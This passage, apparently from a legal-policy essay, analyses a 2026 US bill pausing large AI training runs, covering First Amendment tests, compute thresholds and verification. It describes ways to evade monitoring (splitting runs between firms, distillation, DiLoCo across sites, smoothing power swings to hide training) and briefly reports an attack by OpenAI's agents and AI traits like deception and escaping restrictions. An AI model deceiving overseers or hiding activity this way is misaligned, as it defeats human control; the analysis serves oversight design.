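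The Third Circuit went further in the New Jersey case, which concerned files for printing guns. It held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, and that anyone claiming protection must show that the law burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas. The court borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr: kicking someone in the shins is an excellent way to communicate the idea of doing so, but nobody has a constitutional right to do it. In April the court refused to reopen the decision (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*), and the gun-file company has petitioned the Supreme Court, according to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. The ruling is hard to reconcile with the broader view of Preston Byrne, a lawyer who fights internet censorship,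 who wrote in *Who Aligns the Aligners?* (2026) that software development without criminal intent is generally protected expression.

Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, applied the older cases to AI and concluded that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write in readable languages and discuss with one another, but probably not model weights. His supervisor's team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, calls the paper a starting point on a subject outside the team's expertise. But its conclusion about weights has other support. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a 2024 Lawfare article by law professors and others defending a Californian safety bill, noted that no human writes a model's weights or can read them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment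 Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, described weights as mainly instructions for machines.

Another article in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models are "pure speech" because developers build them out of expression to model expression, and that laws restricting them should therefore face the strictest constitutional test. This argument is more persuasive about a finished model than about training one. A developer that publishes its weights is at least distributing something, and Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks the Supreme Court has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating models released this way. A halt on training avoids most of that difficulty.

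The text of a training program raises a different legal question from running the program. Sanders and Casar would ban the "development" of superintelligence, and a prosecutor might read that word to include publishing a new method. A drafter should confine the offence to running a training program and state that people may still write, publish and teach whatever they like about training.

### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

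If a court found that a halt burdens speech, it would then decide which level of scrutiny to apply. Strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, applies to most laws that restrict speech because of its subject or viewpoint. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, which usually means that no option less restrictive of speech would work. Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its content. Under this test, the law must serve an important interest and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The government does not have to choose the least restrictive option.

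The pause in the 2026 bill would probably face the easier test, because its training compute threshold is the same whether a company trains a model on poetry or on computer code. A challenger would reply that the concern behind the pause is about content, since Congress fears what large models will tell people, such as how to make a virus. The sponsors could weaken that reply by basing their case on what AI systems do and leaving out complaints about misinformation or political bias.

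*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) shows how much this choice can matter. Congress had ordered TikTok's Chinese parent to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The government argued that China could collect data on some 170 million American users and could secretly manipulate what they saw. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It then unanimously upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, relying only on the concern about data collection. The justices deferred to Congress's predictions about national security and did not require proof that China had already misused the data. They also rejected narrower options, such as disclosure rules, because the government could reasonably think these would work less well.

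A government lawyer defending a halt would often cite TikTok v. Garland, but the Court called that ruling narrow and stressed that a foreign adversary controlled the app. The 2026 bill would instead stop American companies from doing their own work. TikTok could also have kept operating under a new owner, whereas an AI company could do nothing by itself to end the pause.

### The 2026 bill under each test

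The government's interest is the easiest part of the defence to establish. Preventing an AI system from causing mass deaths or escaping human control would count as a compelling interest under strict scrutiny, and therefore as an important one under intermediate scrutiny. According to the Lawfare defence of the Californian bill, the Supreme Court has accepted much lesser interests under intermediate scrutiny, including access to broadcast television and the prevention of petty crime.

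Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that the harm is real and not merely conjectural, as the Supreme Court put it in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994). In 2023 it would have had little evidence except forecasts. It could now point to the attack by OpenAI's agents and to warnings from the heads of the companies it wanted to stop. That evidence shows that current models can do damage nobody asked for, but not that the next ones could disempower humanity. Because courts defer to Congress, this evidence would probably be enough for intermediate scrutiny.

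The government would need stronger evidence under strict scrutiny. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children because the state's studies showed only a correlation with aggression, not causation. Mark found some help for the government in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even peaceful legal training. The Court applied a demanding test but did not require proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark thought that courts might find the danger of losing control of AI too abstract, and that the spread of biological weapons with AI's help would be a closer comparison to *Holder*.

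The bill is easier to defend as tailored to its purpose because it leaves a good deal of speech alone. People could still use existing models, build smaller ones and publish research. The lack of an end date is harder to defend. The Lawfare article warned that a safety standard would fail even intermediate scrutiny if officials deliberately made it impossible to meet, and a president could similarly prolong the pause by leaving the new department unstaffed. Having the pause expire on a fixed date unless Congress renewed it would remove this weakness.

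Congress could also choose a narrower measure: require safety tests before release, place outside evaluators in the companies, limit how fast models improve, or halt only developers whose models fail a test. Amodei favours several of these and rejects a pause, so challengers would quote him. The government's best answer is that controls on release can come too late. A test before release would not have prevented the attack by OpenAI's agents, which began inside the company. That answer is enough for intermediate scrutiny, but under strict scrutiny the government would also have to explain why closer supervision of training, which might have prevented the attack, would not work.

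The pause would therefore probably survive intermediate scrutiny, especially if it had an end date, but would probably fail strict scrutiny as it stands. The permanent ban on superintelligence would do better under strict scrutiny because it directly targets the most dangerous systems, but only if its definition of superintelligence is clear enough to enforce.

### Licences and prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before it happens, and courts presume it unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The closest precedent in the government's favour is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge in Wisconsin barred a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper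 published similar material, so no higher court reviewed the order. Sanders and Casar compare their penalties to those for nuclear weapons, but *The Progressive* would help them only a little, because the judge was considering a weapon whose destructive power nobody doubted.

Mark thought that an outright moratorium would come close to a classic prior restraint if the First Amendment protects AI development. The government could answer that the bill's pause is a criminal law, which punishes people after they break it. That answer would not work for the charters and release approvals that follow the pause, because licensing is a standard form of prior restraint when the licensed activity is speech.

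Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that Congress should build First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. The Supreme Court's cases on film censors and parade permits show what such protections involve. Officials need clear standards, so that they cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant. They must decide quickly, a court must be able to review a refusal promptly, and the government should have to justify it. These rules would place little burden on a new department if weights turn out not to be speech, and could keep the licensing system from being struck down if they are.

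The department would also need to be careful about the conditions it attached to a charter. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, Nicolas McMullan and Kevin Frazier (2026) argue that regulating what companies write in the documents that set out their models' values raises First Amendment problems. A rule against models helping with cyberattacks is easier to defend than a rule about which political values they should hold.

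### What courts and states have done so far

No court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment includes a right to train an AI model. The closest rulings concern what companies must disclose and what their chatbots produce.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California over a law requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data, arguing among other things that it forced them to speak. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thought this modest law worth following because the complaint previewed larger constitutional arguments. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, which, as Loring (2026) stressed, is not a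 finding that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed a brief supporting a relaxed test for laws of this kind.

xAI also challenged Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. Its free-speech claims, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists them, include compelled speech and discrimination by viewpoint. The Justice Department joined the case in April 2026, but on equal-protection grounds. A magistrate judge then put enforcement on hold until the court ruled on xAI's request to block the law (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026)). The order followed a joint motion that Colorado's attorney general had signed, so it reveals nothing about the strength of xAI's claims.

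In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide said she was not prepared at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech. But she let the chatbot's maker, Character Technologies, rely on its users' right to receive information, the right Villasenor began with.

Some state legislators have tried to create by statute the right that Villasenor hoped to find in the Constitution. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) bases a right to own and use computing resources on the state constitution's protections for property and free expression. Restrictions on lawful computing must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest", according to the text of the Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025), which is effectively strict scrutiny. Arizona's 2025 law is much narrower and only stops local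 governments from restricting computing in people's homes, as MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* explains. Ohio legislators have proposed an act similar to Montana's, according to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, while New Hampshire legislators have proposed a constitutional amendment.

None of these laws could stop the 2026 bill, because a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state one. Montana's Act would offer limited protection even against a state halt. It is an ordinary statute that a later legislature can amend, and it protects computing only for "lawful purposes", so Montana's lawmakers could argue that a ban on large training runs had made those runs unlawful. New Hampshire's amendment would be harder for state legislators to get around.

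## Defining the banned training and detecting violations

Even if the courts upheld a halt, companies would need to know which training runs it forbids before starting them, so Villasenor's questions about size, measurement and loopholes need answers. In the Brookings article, he also asked whether a moratorium would cover related techniques that let developers build powerful AI with smaller systems. American lawmakers have since tried defining which AI systems a law covers by limiting training compute and by testing what the system can do, and the 2026 bill uses both methods.

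### A compute threshold

The usual American threshold is 10^26 operations. The Biden administration chose it in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it, and California, New York and Illinois have since adopted it, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. It also appears in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced. The bill would require developers above the threshold to join a federal testing programme, but would not halt training. Developers that released a model without joining would pay at least $1 million a day.

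The pause in the 2026 bill starts at 10^25 operations, a tenth of that figure, as Stan reported. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The bill would therefore block another model of GPT-4's size, which the 2023 letter would have allowed.

A developer can estimate the size of a run before starting it. Training data come in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is therefore roughly

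operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

Training a model with 1 trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations (6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13), just over the threshold in S. 2938.

Nvidia's H100 chip, which came out in 2022, has a peak speed of just under 10^15 operations a second in the arithmetic commonly used for training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta got around 40 per cent of that, or about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that speed a chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a run of 10^26 would need about 32,000 chips for that long. Nvidia's later B200 has a peak more than twice as high. The estimates below assume 40 per cent of peak for both chips, and power use of 1.4 kilowatts per H100 and 2 kilowatts per B200, including the rest of the server and the cooling.

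| Size of a 90-day run | H100 chips | Power | B200 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations (S. 2938) | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | 14,000 | 29 megawatts |
| 10^25 operations (2026 bill) | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | 1,400 | 3 megawatts |

Forty-five megawatts would supply about 37,000 American homes.

Counting operations also works better than counting weights. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has 1 trillion weights, like the model in the example, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. But it uses only 32 billion of its weights for any one token, so its main training run took about 3 × 10^24 operations, which is under both thresholds.

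The developer would measure the computation used in a training run, since it has the records. An inspector could check the developer's figure by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours they ran.

### Staying under the threshold

The simplest way to evade the limit is to split the training between companies. One company could train a model to 9 × 10^25 operations and sell the weights to another, which would continue the training and count only its own operations. A drafter can prevent this by making the limit apply to every operation that went into the weights, whoever performed it. California's law counts the original run together with any later training the developer does on an existing model. S. 2938 refers only to the computing power used to train a system, which leaves more room for argument.

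Much of a model's ability now comes from further training after the main run. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. Many of the operations go into producing the attempts, and a company could claim that producing them is running a model rather than training one. The law should count those operations too.

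Distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's answers, is harder to deal with. The small model gains much of the large one's ability, but the operations used to train the large model don't count towards the small one's total. New York's law originally covered distilled models, until legislators removed that provision in March 2026. Restoring it would cover many harmless small models, because developers routinely train on text generated by other models. The Center for Data Innovation adds that newer models do much of their computing while answering questions, which no limit on training compute would cover.

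The threshold would also become outdated. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, in a little over two years a developer could achieve with 10^25 operations what takes 10^26 today. Cheaper computing would also let more developers reach the threshold. Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so the Future of Life Institute's assurance that a pause would affect very few developers would become less true each year.

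Someone therefore has to keep lowering the threshold. Under S. 2938, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. The European Union lets the European Commission amend its threshold of 10^25 as methods improve. Crossing that threshold creates a presumption that developers can rebut.

Any answer to Villasenor's last question, about related techniques, has drawbacks. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would cap training at 10^24 operations and restrict research into more efficient methods. Such a treaty would become outdated much more slowly than one with only a cap. In the United States, however, a ban on that research would conflict with the First Amendment protection for publishing and teaching ideas, a problem that a ban on large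 training runs mostly avoids.

### A test of capabilities

A capability test does not become outdated in this way, because it applies to what a system can do, regardless of how it was built. The bill as introduced defines superintelligence more narrowly than the sponsors' earlier summary did. Stan reported that a system must now beat human performance in most domains or tasks, whereas before it only had to match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The change matters because much current AI arguably meets the earlier test. But developers still have to guess whether "human" means an average person or an expert. The other part of the definition is whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity, which nobody can safely test by experiment.

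The bill also bans systems that are not yet superintelligent but show a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. A system needs only one of the six listed characteristics to be banned. They include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call reported that they also include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Under S. 2938, by contrast, a system counts as superintelligent only if it can work autonomously for long stretches, can match or exceed people at most tasks, and could modify itself in ways that escape human control.

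In November 2026 Del Schlangen objected in the libertarian magazine Reason that the 2026 bill would outlaw AI that the leading laboratories already have. The ban covers developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of the six traits, even inside the company. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI".

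The evidence on research supports Schlangen. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration.

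Deception is an even easier criterion to meet, because any chatbot that can write a convincing scam email arguably has the capacity to deceive. If courts read the list this way, Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI is hard to reconcile with its text. The bill would also be harder to defend under the First Amendment, since people would lose models they already use.

Defining the banned training by capability also poses a practical problem, because a developer often can't know what a model will be able to do until it has trained it. A capability test would therefore mostly govern what the developer does with a finished model. A compute threshold can block training before it starts, because the developer knows how many operations it plans to run.

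### Fair notice

The Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee bars Congress from punishing people under a criminal law so vague that they cannot tell what it forbids, or that police and prosecutors can enforce it as they please. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes posing "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine how someone would ordinarily commit the crime and then guess whether that was risky enough. The Court said it did not generally object to laws under which juries judge the risk of what a defendant actually did.

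The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence resembles the law in *Johnson*, because a jury would have to imagine a system nobody has built and judge how a present trait might contribute to it. The six listed traits give more guidance, and the bill would have a fair chance of surviving if prosecutors could rely only on those. It would probably be too vague if they could add others.

Some of the listed traits are unclear. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's estimate that progress had doubled has a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. A prosecutor could say that progress at three times the earlier rate is "greatly" accelerated, and a company could say that 1.3 times is not. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research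 right now*, read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. They disagreed even though the threshold was defined in writing as progress at twice its earlier rate, and the billLacks such a number.

"Automate" is ambiguous too. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research to AI, and reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a process that needs no humans. Current models fit the first description but not the second. Casar has proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, but Schlangen notes that the present bill uses the term once and doesn't define it.

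The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. To prove recklessness, the government would have to show that a defendant knew of a serious risk that the system had a banned trait and went ahead anyway. Courts often treat this kind of requirement as reducing vagueness, which helps the government a little, but it cannot supply a missing definition.

The vagueness objection and Schlangen's objection partly conflict. Someone whose conduct a law plainly covers generally cannot challenge it as vague because it is unclear in other cases, a rule the Supreme Court applied in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. A laboratory whose models are openly doing its research might lose a vagueness challenge because the bill covers today's AI. A small company with a coding assistant would have a better claim.

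Congress could fix most of the vagueness in the list of traits by having the new department publish specific tests and passing scores, and protecting any developer that relied on a valid result. Large training runs could trigger the tests, and what the developer may do next could depend on the results. The numerical pause is much less vulnerable to a vagueness challenge, and a court could strike down the list of traits while leaving the pause in force.

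### Finding large training runs

Villasenor saw no easy way to list the companies and universities that would have to certify their compliance. For a run of 10^26 operations, the list would be short and include few if any universities, because 32,000 H100s cost about $1 billion at around $30,000 each. Few companies design such chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them, so officials could compile the list from chip sellers' invoices and cloud companies' contracts.

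Self-certification is also more reliable than Villasenor implied if other people report the same facts. The Internal Revenue Service estimates that Americans misreport about 1 per cent of wages that their employers report and withhold tax from, but about 55 per cent of income that hardly anyone else reports. Chip sellers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers could similarly report on AI training.

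Villasenor's contrast with uranium and centrifuges is partly right. Like centrifuges, advanced chips are hard to make and come from few suppliers. But they have many lawful uses, so an inspector could not establish a violation just by finding 32,000 of them.

The physicist Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, puts more emphasis on this difference. In *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Koonin (2026) argues that nuclear inspection works, though imperfectly, because inspectors can visit enrichment plants and reactors, and satellites and air sampling can detect the traces they leave. Even biological weapons can be partly checked, since companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. He sees no equivalent for AI. He argues that a data centre for advertising differs from one for training "only in degree, not in kind",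 and that training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks just like weather forecasting.

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, as in that example, takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, or some 2,000 H100s running for 90 days. This is well below the threshold in S. 2938 and the compute limit in the 2026 bill, so the difficulty of detecting it does not make either unenforceable. Detection would become a serious problem if better methods forced Congress to lower the limit, and Villasenor's and Koonin's arguments get stronger as the limit falls. A run at 10^25 operations on B200 chips already needs only about 3 megawatts, which is easy to overlook in an ordinary data centre. At the level in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, governments would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

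Koonin is mainly concerned with controlling AI worldwide. He accepts that a country's oversight can make companies within its borders more transparent and accountable, and sees "genuine merit" in supervising AI laboratories the way examiners supervise banks.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Large data centres are easy to find. Epoch AI estimates their power from permits and satellite images of their cooling equipment. It is much harder to tell from outside what the chips are doing. Companies are building gigawatt sites, and the 45-megawatt run in the example would use less than 5 per cent of such a site's power. A single run using a whole gigawatt site of H100s could reach 10^26 operations in about four days.

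Power use can help show whether a data centre is training a model. During training, thousands of chips compute together, pause to exchange results, and start again. Meta's engineers found that this could make a data centre's demand swing by tens of megawatts almost at once, whereas demand is steadier at a site answering many users' separate questions. These swings strain the grid, and engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia described ways to smooth them in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), including batteries and software that keeps idle chips busy. A company could use the same methods to hide a training run, even if it had installed them to protect the grid.

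Chips could also keep records. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they are working on. The developer would later tell inspectors how it had trained the model, and the inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to check whether the results matched the fingerprints. This could expose a false account of a run's size. It would not help with chips that inspectors don't know about, so Shavit also wanted to track chip sales.

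In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that governments could eventually combine six largely independent verification methods, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. One method relies on security features built into chips, two on separate devices attached to the chips, and three on people, including whistleblowers. They considered thousands of advanced chips, not small clusters, and warned that nobody had yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices.

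Another idea is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips, so that they can still run models that answer questions but cannot easily train a large model together. DiLoCo, a training method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, weakens this limit. In their experiments with eight groups of chips, it performed as well as ordinary training while exchanging 500 times less data. A company could use a similar method to spread a banned run over ten smaller sites, so inspectors would need to add up each company's computing use across all its sites and cloud accounts.

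An American moratorium would not have to wait for most of this technology, because Congress could let inspectors enter data centres, read the records of what the chips had run and question staff. The government might be able to check a few dozen large operators even if, as Villasenor argued, it could not check every company. It would need to hire experts, though, and the laboratories pay them far more than the government does.

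### Whistleblowers and outside evaluators

Villasenor treated a whistleblower as a lucky exception, but secrecy is difficult when several hundred people help build a large model, as they did with Llama 3. California, where most leading laboratories are headquartered, already bars employers from retaliating against workers who report a suspected breach of federal law to the government. Its 2025 AI law added protection for staff who assess catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These laws would be most useful against a secret run at a big laboratory, but would do little about a small team whose members all wanted to break the law.

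Since 19 November 2026, a federal rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The rule does not restrict American companies training AI in the United States. But to comply, data-centre operators must know who their large customers are and how much computing they use. A moratorium could require operators to report the same facts about American customers.

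Some outside evaluators already work inside AI laboratories. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR employees had access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. Under the arrangement OpenAI announced in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), METR and three other organisations have access within agreed limits, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

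An evaluator with broad access would probably notice a run that occupied tens of thousands of chips for three months. But these evaluators study risks, have no duty to report a banned run to the government, and have access only because companies grant it voluntarily. A company planning to violate a moratorium would have a reason to end that access, so Congress would have to make it compulsory for every developer able to train above the limit.
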